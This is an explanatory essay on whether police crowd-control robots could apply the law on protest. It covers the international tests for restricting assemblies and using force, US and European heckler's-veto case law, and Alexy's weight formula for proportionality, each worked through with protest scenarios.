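# Police and crowd-control robots: deciding between free speech, assembly and public order when force is automated

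## What the law asks of police at a protest

Crowd-control robots are ground or aerial machines that police use, or might use, to watch a gathering, give it orders, block its way or apply force to the people in it. With some, an officer at a distance picks each target and gives the command. Designers have proposed others that would act without an officer's command. The law on protest policing addresses human officers. It sets out when they may interfere with a gathering and how much force they may use, and leaves a good deal to their judgement. Whether a machine could take over any of those decisions depends on what they involve.

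In an ordinary case, three hundred people march through a city centre and sit down across a main road, blocking traffic. At the edge of the group, four or five people throw bottles at the police. The officer in command can wait, send someone to negotiate with the organisers, arrest the people throwing bottles, or disperse the crowd by ordering everyone to leave and forcing out those who stay.

### Whose rights, and which of them police may limit

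The marchers have an interest in speech and in assembly, which means gathering to express something together. Everyone in the road, including the police, has an interest in not getting hurt. Drivers want to reach their destinations, and nearby residents want some quiet. The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a United Nations treaty, protects most of these interests, but to different degrees.

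Article 19 forbids states from interfering with the right to hold opinions, but it allows them to restrict the expression of opinions by law where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 21 protects peaceful assembly and allows restrictions that conform with the law and are "necessary in a democratic society" to protect national security, public safety, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. Article 12 allows similar limits on the drivers' freedom of movement, so neither the drivers nor the protesters blocking the road have an absolute claim against the other.

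Bodily safety has stronger protection. Article 7 prohibits torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and lists no purposes that could justify an exception. Article 6 prohibits arbitrary killing. A government may not suspend either article, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation (Article 4). So even when a government meets the conditions for cutting a march short for the sake of other people, it may not treat a marcher cruelly for that reason.

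Public order is the ground for restriction that best fits the sit-down, and also the easiest to stretch. In police work it usually means the absence of violence and serious disruption in public places. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, reads it more broadly. Its *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* defines public order as the sum of the rules that keep society functioning, and counts respect for the right of assembly among those rules. On that reading, a commander cannot simply weigh order against the protest. The Committee added that some peaceful assemblies are deliberately disruptive and still call for considerable toleration.

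### May police restrict the assembly?

Article 21 protects only peaceful assemblies, so the commander must first decide whether the march is peaceful. The UN Human Rights Committee described violence as physical force against others that is likely to cause injury, death or serious damage to property. Throwing a glass bottle at someone's head fits that description, but pushing, shoving and stopping traffic do not. Police may not attribute isolated violence to the other participants or to the assembly as a whole. Taking part in the gathering loses the protection of Article 21 only when violence is "manifestly widespread". With five throwers among three hundred people, only the throwers lose that protection, and they keep their other rights under the treaty, including those in Articles 6 and 7.

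Any restriction on the march must then pass a four-part test, which this report calls the restriction test. The authorities must prove that the restriction meets each part.

The restriction needs a legal basis, so an order based only on a commander's irritation does not qualify. The Committee asks that the law be precise enough for people to decide how to behave, and that it not give officials "unfettered or sweeping discretion".

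Any restriction on a protest must serve one of the aims listed in Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the list is exhaustive. Protecting people from thrown bottles and getting an ambulance through are legitimate aims, but sparing the government embarrassment is not. Restrictions must also, in principle, have nothing to do with the protest's message.

The Committee considers a restriction necessary only if it answers a pressing social need and is the least intrusive measure that would achieve the lawful aim. A reasonable or expedient restriction can still fail this test. In the example, the police could redirect traffic, negotiate for one open lane, or arrest the five people throwing objects. If any of these would deal with the danger, ordering three hundred people to leave is unnecessary.

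The last requirement is proportionality, which means that the harm a measure does must not outweigh the good it achieves. The Committee calls this a "value assessment", in which the authorities weigh the damage to the right against the benefit to the permitted aim. Legal theorists have tried to express that weighing as a formula, but the Committee does not specify units for measuring the damage or the benefit.

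Dispersal is close to a last resort. Police may disperse an assembly when it is no longer peaceful as a whole, or when there is clear evidence of an imminent threat of serious violence that more proportionate measures, such as targeted arrests, could not reasonably address. When a peaceful assembly is highly disruptive, for example because it blocks traffic for a long time, police may generally disperse it only if the disruption is "serious and sustained". Only an official with proper authority may give the order.

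These requirements can conflict. Legality favours precise laws that leave officials little discretion, but the Committee also wants restrictions to be based on a differentiated or individualised assessment of the participants' conduct and the assembly concerned, and it presumes that blanket restrictions are disproportionate. An official who only applied a precise rule uniformly could meet the requirement of precision without making that assessment.

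### May police use this force on this person?

Suppose the commander passes the restriction test. The blocked road is the only route to a hospital, several hours have gone by, negotiation has failed, and a senior officer lawfully orders the crowd to disperse. Most people leave, but forty stay. An officer stands over one of them, a woman sitting with her arms linked to her neighbours', and has to decide what to do to her.

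A separate body of law governs that decision. Its main text is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana. The principles are not a treaty, and Heyns (2014), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, classed them as "soft law" but noted that they are widely accepted as an authoritative statement of the law. Christof Heyns was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killing, and much of his report concerns lethal force, so some of his requirements are stricter than those for a shove or an armlock. The law on force at assemblies comes down to four requirements, which together make up the force test.

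The necessity test also applies to force. Principle 4 requires officers to try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and allows force only if other means fail or hold out no promise of success. Under Principle 13, officers dispersing an unlawful but non-violent gathering must avoid force or, where that is impracticable, keep it to the minimum. For force that could kill, Heyns divided necessity into three questions: whether the officer could achieve the aim without such force, whether the amount is more than the aim requires, and whether this person presents an immediate threat, meaning one that is seconds rather than hours away.

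Principle 5 requires officers to act in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and to the legitimate objective. Heyns pictured necessity as a ladder of increasing force, and proportionality as the limit on how far up it an officer may go, even when only a higher rung would work. His example is a fleeing thief who endangers nobody. Shooting may be the only way to stop him, so it could be "necessary" in the narrow sense, but it is still unlawful, and the officer must let him escape.

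The 1990 text's provisions on training, warnings and the careful evaluation of weapons serve the purpose of precaution, although the text does not use that word. Heyns treated precaution as an often overlooked requirement that authorities plan to prevent situations where they must decide whether to use force, and to limit the damage if such situations arise. He cited *McCann and Others v the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1995. Soldiers had killed a group of people in the honest but mistaken belief that the group was about to set off a bomb. The court found a violation in the control and organisation of the operation, but not in the soldiers' use of force itself. Mistakes made well before a confrontation can therefore make a death unlawful even when the person who fired acted in good faith. For a robot, much of the relevant conduct would happen before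 the confrontation, when people test it, buy it, set its limits and train its operators.

Individual assessment means judging each person by their own conduct rather than by membership of a crowd. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote that police should direct force, "as far as possible", at a specific individual or group engaged in or threatening violence. It also advised against any force likely to cause more than negligible injury to people who resist passively. The phrase "as far as possible" leaves room for some loss of individual assessment, because police cannot confine tear gas or water cannon to specific people. The Committee accepts these less-lethal weapons, which are meant to subdue or disperse people with a lower risk of death, as a last resort, after a spoken warning and with time for people to leave.

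The lawful dispersal order gives the police a legitimate objective, but it settles little about what force they may use on the seated woman. Two officers may probably lift her and carry her to the pavement. They should not strike her or use a stun device on her, even if that would clear the road sooner. The woman beside her may be trying to stand but unable to. A man further along may have just stopped resisting, and the Committee permits no more force once the need for it has passed.

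Force can also be lawful when dispersal is not. While the march is still peaceful and the police have no ground for dispersing it, an officer may use proportionate force to seize a man who is about to throw another bottle. The two tests are therefore separate, and meeting the test for restricting a march does not make everyone in it liable to force. A commander may have an hour to decide whether to restrict an event, but the justification for using force against one person can disappear in the time it takes him to put down a bottle.

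### Rules, standards and the vehicle in the park

Some of these requirements are rules and others are standards. Louis Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) distinguishes the two by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or other body settles the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges what they did. The Committee holds that police may never use firearms in fully automatic mode at an assembly, which is a rule. Principle 13, which restricts force "to the minimum extent necessary", is a standard, so nobody can tell from it before a march how hard an officer may pull on a linked arm.

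Heyns examined the legislation of 146 countries and found problems with both open standards and specific rules. Many laws contained standards such as "use all reasonable means necessary". Without explicit requirements of necessity and proportionality, he argued, such phrases give officers wide, uncontrolled discretion and rule out effective accountability. Discretion also leaves room for prejudice, and Heyns noted that police at times use more violence against certain groups because of institutional racism or ethnic discrimination. Other countries had more specific rules, some of which allowed lethal force to make an arrest whenever the suspected offence carried a long enough sentence, often ten years or more. Officers can apply such a rule predictably, but the length of a sentence is a poor guide to whether a fleeing suspect is dangerous. Heyns looked only at statutes, not at court decisions,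 police orders or actual practice, so his survey cannot show how often people are harmed by the faults he found.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the work that rules and standards require. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to decide their content in advance. Standards usually take more work to apply, because each person deciding how to act, and each court reviewing that decision, has to work out what the standard requires. Rules therefore save work overall when the same situation recurs often enough. If creating a rule takes *R* hours and creating a standard takes *S*, and each application takes *r* hours under the rule and *s* under the standard, the rule takes less total time once the number of applications exceeds (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*). With invented figures of 1,000 hours against 100 for drafting, and 1 hour against 10 for each application,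 the rule takes less time after 100 cases. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a norm when they can easily find out what it requires. For example, a protester who knows exactly when an order to leave becomes binding can obey it.

This calculation leaves out the harm from a wrong answer, which at a protest may be the loss of an eye. Kaplow also distinguished when lawmakers supply a law's detail from how much detail it contains, so a rule set in advance can still be detailed. The ten-year-sentence rule goes wrong largely because it depends on one fact and leaves out the threat that the person poses. Legislators could write a longer rule that took the threat into account. Legal philosophers have long disputed how far added detail can fix a rule.

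In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Logic cannot decide those cases because it applies only after someone has classified the facts. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded," he wrote. Someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies, with all the consequences of that decision.

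A longer definition does not obviously help. Course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) describe how a judge might derive a definition of "vehicle" from past cases. If every vehicle so far had four wheels, normally travelled on land and could carry a person, a definition based on those features would let helicopters land in the park and keep wheelchairs out. It would fit all the old cases but produce nonsense in new ones because it ignores the rule's purpose. The notes also record Hart's reply to critics of this sort, that they exaggerate how much of the law is unclear.

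*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) describes how Lon Fuller, answering Hart in the same journal, used a counterexample to argue that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. If Hart is right, a machine could handle clear cases from the words of a rule alone, provided it could also detect when a case was no longer clear. On Fuller's view, even the easy cases require an understanding of the rule's purpose, which we fail to notice only because we supply it without effort.

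Borderline cases arise quickly under the Committee's account of violence. Throwing a glass bottle hard at an officer's face is clearly violent. Lobbing an empty plastic bottle high into open road is a harder case, as is throwing a full one to a thirsty friend on the far side of the police line. A camera might record much the same arc in all three cases. They differ in the likelihood of injury and, in the last case, in what the thrower was trying to do.

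### Who decides, the officer or the machine

Police can divide the work between officer and machine in three ways, and public argument about "police robots" often runs them together.

In a remote-controlled system, a person decides on each use of force and the machine delivers it. Heyns described armed drones as unmanned aircraft whose operators on the ground decide whom to target and when to release the weapon. People still apply both legal tests, but the remote system changes what they can perceive. An officer watching a screen may not hear a man on the ground shouting that he can't move his leg.

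A system can also recommend a response and leave a person to approve it. Software might mark one face in the crowd as a bottle-thrower and suggest what to do, and an officer would then confirm or refuse. The officer formally decides, but meaningful human control requires a person who understands the situation and can decide on or stop each use of force. Whether the officer has that control depends on the time and information available. An officer with a live view, a stated reason for the suggestion and half a minute to think may well be applying the force test. On a busy day, the same product might give the officer only two seconds and a red outline around a stranger, and the officer would then mostly be approving the software's classification.

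An autonomous system, once switched on, selects and carries out actions without a further human decision. Heyns described autonomous weapons in much the same way and said that no one had yet deployed them as of 2014. The UN Human Rights Committee has since rejected their use for lethal force at assemblies. An automated force decision occurs when an autonomous system uses force or selects a target with no person deciding in that instance. People still made choices earlier, when they wrote the limits, picked the training data or set a threshold for what counts as a throw.

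A standard such as "the minimum extent necessary" lets an officer decide at the scene what it requires. A machine with no officer behind each decision can apply only what somebody has already decided, so for the person facing it, the standard has become something close to a rule. If the machine relies on a model that engineers trained on examples, what the standard requires is still fixed in advance, but no one can read it in advance, so the protester loses the predictability that makes rules attractive. A court can still apply the original standard to the police force that deployed the machine, but only after the injury has happened.

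Police could also easily automate only half of the job. A commander could consider the restriction test with care, lawfully order the road cleared, and then switch on a machine to move whoever remained. A person would have made the decision about the crowd, but unless someone also considered the woman with linked arms individually, the machine would act on her according to settings chosen before she sat down.

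## A lawful speaker and a hostile crowd

In another version of the march through the city centre, the marchers are keeping to an agreed route, and the people throwing bottles are onlookers who object to their message. The commander could arrest the throwers, put a line of officers between the two groups, or send the marchers home. Sending the marchers home would probably calm the street soonest, since they are in one place and willing to follow instructions. But it would also give the throwers what they wanted and a reason to throw bottles at the next march.

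American lawyers call that outcome the heckler's veto. In *Bible Believers v. Wayne County* (2015), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Michigan, credited the phrase to the legal scholar Harry Kalven. He wrote in 1965 that if police can silence a speaker to calm a crowd, hecklers can get rid of anyone they dislike by being hostile enough. English judges had dealt with the same problem more than eighty years earlier.

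### From Weston-super-Mare to Syracuse

In the early 1880s the Salvation Army, a Christian movement, marched through the English seaside town of Weston-super-Mare singing hymns and playing instruments. A loose band of opponents, the Skeleton Army, kept disrupting the processions. Two magistrates put up a public notice, which an MP later quoted in Parliament, about a "riotous and tumultuous assembly" in the town. When the Salvationists marched again, magistrates held that their leaders had taken part in an unlawful assembly and bound them over, meaning they had to promise to keep the peace.

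Two High Court judges reversed that order in *Beatty v Gillbanks* (1882). They accepted that people are liable for the natural consequences of their actions, but held that an opponent's unlawful attack was not a natural consequence of a lawful march, even if the marchers knew it would happen. According to The Spectator's report on the judgment, *The Law and the Salvation Army*, the magistrates were entitled to forbid riotous processions, but their mistake was to assume that every procession was riotous.

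*Beatty* settled who was to blame for the disorder, but not what police should do while it is going on. On that question, American law at first favoured the police. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feiner v. New York* (1951). One evening in March 1949 Irving Feiner, a student, stood on a wooden box in Syracuse, New York, and spoke through loudspeakers to 75 or 80 people, black and white. He was advertising a meeting that had moved to a hotel after the city cancelled a permit to use a school. He called President Truman a bum and the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, a "Nazi Gestapo". By the officers' account, he also urged black people to rise up in arms for their rights. Some people pushed and muttered, and one man told the two policemen present that if they did not get Feiner off the box, he would. Over four or five minutes, an officer told Feiner three times to stop,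 then arrested him. A judge sentenced him to thirty days.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the police had acted because of the reaction to the speech and not because of its content. He also wrote that Feiner had passed from argument into incitement to riot. Nobody has a right to incite a riot, but if the reaction alone justified the police action, one man's threat had ended a lawful speech.

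Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, noted that the man who made the threat had his wife and two small children with him, and that nothing showed he had got close enough to carry it out. Black argued that police must make all reasonable efforts to protect a lawful speaker before interfering with him, even if that means arresting the person who threatens him. The Syracuse officers had not tried to calm the crowd or clear a path along the pavement.

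### Protecting the speaker first

Black's view gained ground during the civil rights movement. In *Edwards v. South Carolina* (1963), 187 black students marched in small groups to the state house in Columbia, where between 200 and 300 white onlookers gathered. Police expected trouble from some of the onlookers, so they told the students to disperse and arrested them when they did not. The Supreme Court reversed the students' convictions for breach of the peace. It held that a state may not punish speech because it stirs people to anger, and that the evidence showed only that the students' opinions were unpopular enough to attract a crowd and require police protection. The case was fairly easy because nobody had threatened violence and plenty of officers were present. The Court distinguished *Feiner* as a case about incitement.

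In *Gregory v. City of Chicago* (1969), marchers protesting the slow integration of Chicago's schools walked around the mayor's home while onlookers threw rocks and eggs at them. The police tried to protect the march, then decided that the onlookers were close to rioting and ordered the marchers to leave. The marchers refused, and the city prosecuted them for disorderly conduct. The Supreme Court called it a simple case and overturned the convictions because nothing showed that the marchers had been disorderly. It said they had been convicted for demonstrating, not for disobeying an officer, so it did not have to decide whether the order to leave was lawful.

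The Sixth Circuit addressed that gap in *Bible Believers*. In 2012 a group of evangelists walked through an Arab cultural festival in Dearborn, Michigan, with signs insulting Islam and a pig's head on a spike. Teenagers threw bottles, eggs and milk crates, and something cut the leader's face. The sheriff's office had about fifty officers at the festival, nineteen of them with no fixed post so they could respond to trouble. On the evangelists' video, the throwing stopped whenever officers came near, even when four of them rode past on horseback. The officers cited one thrower, gave three warnings and briefly detained three juveniles. Then they told the evangelists to leave or face a citation for disorderly conduct.

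The full court ruled for the evangelists. It held that police must make genuine efforts to protect a lawful speaker by less restrictive means before removing him on safety grounds. The judges said police could have kept officers close by, put up a barricade, arrested more of the throwers or called for reinforcements. Officers may retreat if they would otherwise get hurt, and they may disperse the whole crowd if necessary, but they may not silence the speaker because it is easier than dealing with the people breaking the law.

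Several judges dissented. Judge Gibbons wrote that the earlier cases concerned violence that police feared, whereas in Dearborn it had already begun. This is hard to reconcile with *Gregory*, where onlookers threw rocks and eggs, although that case concerned a criminal conviction, not how police should handle a fight. Judge Rogers thought that the evangelists were the real hecklers, since they had come from elsewhere to disrupt a minority's festival. He warned that under the ruling, provocateurs could tell the police in advance, insult people until somebody threw something, and then demand a police guard.

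*Feiner* still gives some support to police who silence a speaker because the crowd is hostile. The Supreme Court has distinguished it but never overruled it, and Wayne County relied on it in *Bible Believers*. The Sixth Circuit read it narrowly, as a case about a speaker who incites his audience, and added that what Feiner said would no longer count as incitement. Courts outside the Sixth Circuit do not have to adopt that reading. The county's lawyers had also quoted a 1975 Sixth Circuit decision that let officers remove a speaker for his own protection when defending him would unreasonably expose them to injury. A programmer who encoded the quoted sentence in 2012 would have missed the condition that removal was a last resort. The court later overruled part of the 1975 decision in *Bible Believers*.

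European law contains a similar duty but gives the police more discretion. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Plattform "Ärzte für das Leben" v. Austria* (1988), doctors who campaigned against abortion complained that police had failed to protect two of their demonstrations. At Stadl-Paura in 1980, the organisers changed their route shortly before setting off, when most officers were already in place along the old one. About 500 opponents tried to drown out an open-air service with loudspeakers and threw eggs and clumps of grass. Riot units stood by and formed a cordon only when fighting was about to start. In Salzburg two years later, 100 officers shielded the demonstrators from about 350 opponents and then cleared the square.

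The Court rejected Austria's argument that freedom of assembly only forbids the state to interfere. It held that demonstrators must be able to gather without fearing violence from their opponents, and that the right to counter-demonstrate does not extend to stopping somebody else's demonstration. But the state had to take only reasonable measures and did not have to guarantee the result, and the Court left the choice of means largely to the authorities. The doctors lost because Austria had done enough. Austrian officials had defended the wait at Stadl-Paura as a way to avoid worse trouble, and a robot that moved in when the first egg was thrown might well have started the fight. *Simultaneous assemblies and counter-demonstrations*, a guide to assembly law, recognises both the duty to protect the original demonstration and the right of demonstrators to gather within sight and sound of their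 audience, so keeping the groups far apart is not a simple solution either.

### When the speaker is the danger

Police may sometimes stop the speaker because the speech itself is unlawful. The main American example is incitement, which the Supreme Court defined in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a Ku Klux Klan case. A state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The Sixth Circuit added in *Bible Believers* that the words must at least implicitly encourage violence or lawbreaking. This test is hard to meet. In 1982 the Supreme Court found no incitement in a speaker's warning to people who broke a boycott that "we're gonna break your damn neck."

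A machine at the scene would have some evidence of what the speaker said. A great deal in Feiner's trial depended on one phrase. The officers testified that he told black listeners to rise up in arms. According to Justice Black, reliable witnesses swore that Feiner had urged people to go *arm in arm*, black and white together, to the hotel, and the officers mentioned "in arms" only after leading questions from the prosecution. A clear recording could have settled which phrase he used, but not whether "rise up in arms" was an instruction or, as Black thought, a figure of speech.

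Most evidence of *intent* is found away from the scene. Before the Dearborn festival, the evangelists' lawyers had written to the county asking for police protection, and the Sixth Circuit took this as a sign that the group did not want a riot. No camera at the festival could have recorded that letter. A system could search a speaker's messages and old posts instead, but the police would then be monitoring people because they planned to speak. Courts struggle to determine intent even after months of preparation. The Sixth Circuit quoted the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thought that prosecutors would rarely have enough evidence of intent to put the question to a jury.

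To assess *imminence*, software could detect words such as "now" or "tonight" and check whether a possible target is within reach, but those cues can mislead. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), people were already resisting the police when a protester among them shouted that the crowd would take the street again. The Supreme Court held that he could not be punished, because he had not urged his listeners to take any particular action.

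*Likelihood* is the part a machine could estimate best, using the crowd's density, speed and noise, and records of earlier protests. But a 70 per cent chance of violence might arise because the speaker's supporters are about to do what he asks, or because his opponents are about to attack him. Only the first can be incitement, and the Sixth Circuit expressly held that a crowd's hostile reaction does not turn protected speech into incitement. A system that measured likelihood well but guessed at the words and the intent would end up applying the worse part of *Feiner*, under which the crowd's reaction is reason enough to stop the speaker.

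### One recording, three responses

Imagine a woman speaking through a megaphone in a public square. Over ten seconds, cameras and microphones pick up shouting, a surge of about thirty people and an object flying through the air. Each of these invented scenes could produce that record.

| What is happening | What decides the matter | What police should do |
|---|---|---|
| She says that her listeners' religion is false. They shout and press towards her, and somebody at the back throws an empty carton. | She has urged no violence. The danger comes from the listeners, and nobody saw who threw the carton. | **Protect the speaker.** Officers stand between her and the crowd while she carries on. |
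| She gives the same speech. As the crowd presses in, one man throws a glass bottle at her head. | One identifiable person has attacked her. | **Arrest the attacker.** She may carry on, with protection. |
| She points at a man across the square and tells her supporters to beat him now. They run at him, and one throws a bottle. | She is urging immediate violence, seems to mean it, and her listeners are acting on it. | **Stop the speaker.** Officers also protect the man and arrest those attacking him. |

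A camera could identify the third scene by the direction of the surge, since the crowd runs away from the speaker there and at her in the first two. That clue disappears if her target stands beside her or her own supporters rush forward to shield her. Arresting the bottle-thrower requires picking the right person out of a moving crowd, and software can make mistakes there too. Telling the religious speech from the call to beat someone requires understanding what the words mean.

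Putting officers, or possibly a remote-controlled barrier, in front of whoever the crowd is surging toward would help in every row. It doesn't require judging the speech, and it gives a person time to listen to what the speaker is saying before anyone decides to stop her.

### The pull towards removing the speaker

Suppose engineers give a system the single goal of minimizing expected injuries. In this invented example, it estimates 0.2 injuries if police escort the speaker away and 1.0 if they protect her where she stands, so it recommends escorting her away. Real estimates will often favor removal too, because moving a few people who will comply is usually safer than controlling a large crowd that won't. At Dearborn, the leader of the evangelists estimated that 200 children were throwing bottles, while his own small group left once an officer firmly threatened a citation.

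It would help a little if the system also counted injuries at future events, because it might then find that removing a speaker encourages the next hostile crowd. But it would need data on how groups respond to police decisions over months or years, and it would still place no value on the speech itself.

Engineers could instead add a penalty for silencing a lawful speaker, equal to, say, two injuries. Removal now scores 2.2 against 1.0 for protection, so the system protects her. But if the hecklers bring enough people to raise the expected injuries from protecting her to 3.0, the system removes her again. The penalty only raises how violent a crowd must be to get her removed. Any proportionality score that trades speech against safety on one scale will be open to the same tactic, unless it weights speech so heavily that safety hardly matters.

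The duty in *Bible Believers* instead rules out removal, however well removal scores, until police have made genuine efforts to protect the speaker by milder means. A programmer could write this as a constraint that stops the system from recommending a lawful speaker's removal unless officers have tried to separate the groups and arrest the attackers and have called for help, or those steps are impossible. This would correct the tendency to recommend removal in a case like Dearborn, where the police had hardly used the officers they had.

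It would work less well where the police have made some effort and the dispute is whether they did enough. After the festival, the sheriff's office reported that officers had immediately taken into custody anyone they saw throwing things. The judges, who had the video, remarked that the officers "apparently did not see very much." Software could easily repeat that failure by recording a warning, a deployment and an attempted arrest within a minute, then treating removal of the speaker as an allowed option. Genuine effort is a standard that somebody has to apply to the facts of the day.

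Someone must also tell the system who the speaker is. Judge Rogers would have treated the festival-goers as the speakers. The majority chose the evangelists, because they were peaceful and other people were throwing things at them. Protecting whoever is not using violence is a workable first approximation, but Rogers expected provocateurs to exploit it. A published and perfectly predictable constraint would make it easier for them to plan on police protection, even though Kaplow counted predictability as a strength of rules. The majority accepted that risk, probably rightly, since the alternative lets the violent side choose who speaks.

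Machines might change one part of this balance. The court excused officers from protecting a speaker when doing so would get them hurt. A police force that could put a remote-controlled barrier in front of her would find it harder to argue that protecting her was too dangerous. Any force the machine used on the hecklers would still have to satisfy the force test for each of them.

### Neutrality about content

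American courts are especially suspicious of restrictions that depend on what a speaker says. A limit on loudspeakers after ten at night applies to every message, but if the government bans loudspeakers for only one religion, it must show that the ban is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A machine might seem able to stay neutral by ignoring the words and responding only to noise, movement and injuries.

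Case law rules out that approach. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that listeners' reaction to speech is not a content-neutral basis for regulating it. People get angry at a speaker's message, so a system that silences whoever provokes the most anger is sorting speakers by message, even if it can't hear them, and the burden falls on unpopular views. A model trained on police records from South Carolina in the early 1960s could have learned, correctly, that placards about civil rights predict a hostile crowd, and then advised police to send the student demonstrators home.

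A system that does interpret words can go wrong more directly. One of the signs at Dearborn read "Islam Is A Religion of Blood and Murder", and another read "Turn or Burn". Software looking for violent vocabulary would flag both, although neither was a call to violence. It might miss a speaker who nods towards a shop and quietly tells his friends that they know what to do. Groups also differ in their slang, religious language and humour. If the people who labelled the training examples were less familiar with one group's habits, the system would make more mistakes about that group and so favour some views over others, even though nobody had chosen this.

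The *Brandenburg* test requires somebody to consider what a speaker says, so police cannot avoid the problem by forbidding the system to consider content. They can ask that the same conduct and the same degree of encouragement to break the law lead to the same decision, whatever cause the speaker supports. Engineers could test part of this by keeping a scene fixed and changing only the message, for example by replacing an anti-Muslim slogan with an anti-Christian one of equal force. If the recommendation changes, the system is not neutral. This test would miss bias in how the system responds to the audience, because in a real square the new slogan would draw a different crowd. To catch that bias, the engineers would also have to keep the words fixed, make the listeners angrier, and check that the system gives the speaker more protection.

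Wayne County argued that its written plan for the festival was neutral and that its officers had considered only public safety. The Sixth Circuit held that the plan's neutrality was irrelevant because the plan let officers decide from the crowd's reaction that a speaker had become a danger. A police force likewise could not defend a machine merely by pointing to neutral instructions if the machine was more likely to classify a speaker as a danger when the audience was angrier.

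## A blocked road and the attempt to calculate proportionality

Counting the removal of a speaker as two injuries is a crude way to put a number on a right. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a more careful way, in response to critics who had complained that judges have no rational standard for balancing rights against public aims. His formula lists the judgements a balancing decision requires and shows how they combine. Alexy's formula is the best-known attempt to write proportionality as arithmetic, so anyone who wants a machine to apply proportionality is likely to start there.

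*On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) begins with how a judge applies a rule by working through a chain of statements. For example, murderers go to prison for life, a treacherous killing is murder, and killing a sleeping person who has taken no special precautions is treacherous, so a man who killed such a person goes to prison for life. The conclusion follows logically, but someone still has to justify each statement. In hard cases, there are good reasons on both sides and no single chain settles the matter. Alexy designed his formula to play the same role in those cases, using arithmetic instead of logic.

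### The six numbers

German constitutional law counts necessity as a part of proportionality, along with a requirement that the measure actually help to achieve its aim. The formula leaves both aside and deals only with the weighing of harm against good. It rests on what Alexy called the Law of Balancing, which holds that the more a measure harms one right, the more important the competing aim must be. In its full form the formula is:

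*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂)

The top line describes the right, and the bottom line the competing aim. *I*₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and *I*₂ is how important the aim is in this case, which Alexy measured by asking how much harm would follow if the authorities did nothing. *I*₁ and *I*₂ each take the value 1 for light, 2 for moderate or 4 for serious.

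*A*, the abstract weight, is how much a right or aim matters apart from the facts of any case, measured on the same scale. (Alexy's own symbol for it is another *W*.) He gave life a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes, but thought many constitutional principles have equal abstract weight. When they do, the two values cancel out.

*R* is the reliability of each side's factual assumptions, set at 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. This reflects a second law, that a heavier interference needs more certain premises. The right prevails if *W* is above 1, and the aim prevails if it is below 1.

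### A sit-down on a bridge

Suppose two hundred people sit down across a bridge and the police consider how to respond. In this example, freedom of assembly and the interests of people who need to cross each have an abstract weight of 2. The police are certain that tear gas would end the assembly, so using it would seriously interfere with freedom of assembly.

| Measure and aim | The assembly | The aim | *W* | Result |
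|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, to relieve traffic, on doubtful evidence of harm | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2 | 4 | The assembly prevails |
| Gas, because an ambulance certainly cannot pass | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 1 | Tie |
| Opening one lane for the ambulance | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 0.25 | The aim prevails |

The first and third results match what most people would say without a formula, but the second, a tie, is harder to judge. Alexy treated ties as cases of discretion, which matter for dividing power between legislatures and the courts that review them. But in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, Alexy (2003) also stated a rule that an interference is disproportionate unless it prevents a harm at least as intense. Equal harm satisfies that rule, so a tie would let the police use the gas under this part of the test.

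If an interference is graded "serious" and "certain" and the abstract weights are equal, the authorities can at best tie, because the scale has no higher grades. Whether police may ever gas a peaceful crowd then depends on which side wins a tie. In an autonomous machine, a programmer could decide this without noticing, by typing "less than or equal to 1" instead of "less than 1".

The grades affect the result even more. Suppose three advisers each propose one change, each starting from the tie. A police adviser argues that the effects of gas pass quickly, so the interference is only moderate. The top line falls to 4 and *W* to 0.5, which clearly favours using gas. Another adviser points out that the ambulance can take a different bridge and lose only a few minutes. The importance of clearing this one drops to moderate, *W* rises to 2, and gas is ruled out. A third adviser says that the patient's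 life is at stake and life deserves an abstract weight of 4, which makes *W* 0.5. All three have done the arithmetic correctly, and only the second disputed a fact about the bridge.

They have also left out the protesters' bodily safety. Gas interferes with that as well as with their assembly, but the table counts only the assembly. Alexy noted that the formula needs extending when more than two principles collide, but someone has to notice the extra principle first. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, lists such choices among the powers that the method gives to a judge, who decides which principles to balance, what the legal text means and how much each interest weighs.

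The result also depends on which options are considered. The formula compares one measure with doing nothing, so if nobody suggests opening a lane, the calculation for gas ends in a tie and the gas may be used. The requirement of necessity is supposed to prevent this. Alexy explained necessity as avoiding waste: if a milder measure works equally well, the protesters can be better off without making the patient worse off. He added that this holds only if the milder measure does not harm a third interest. A lane of moving traffic beside people sitting on the ground might well cause such harm, and the interests would then have to be weighed again. A negotiator at the scene could ask the protesters to stand up for ambulances and sit down behind them. Software that chooses between waiting, warning and releasing gas would not produce this option, however well its designers had tuned the numbers.

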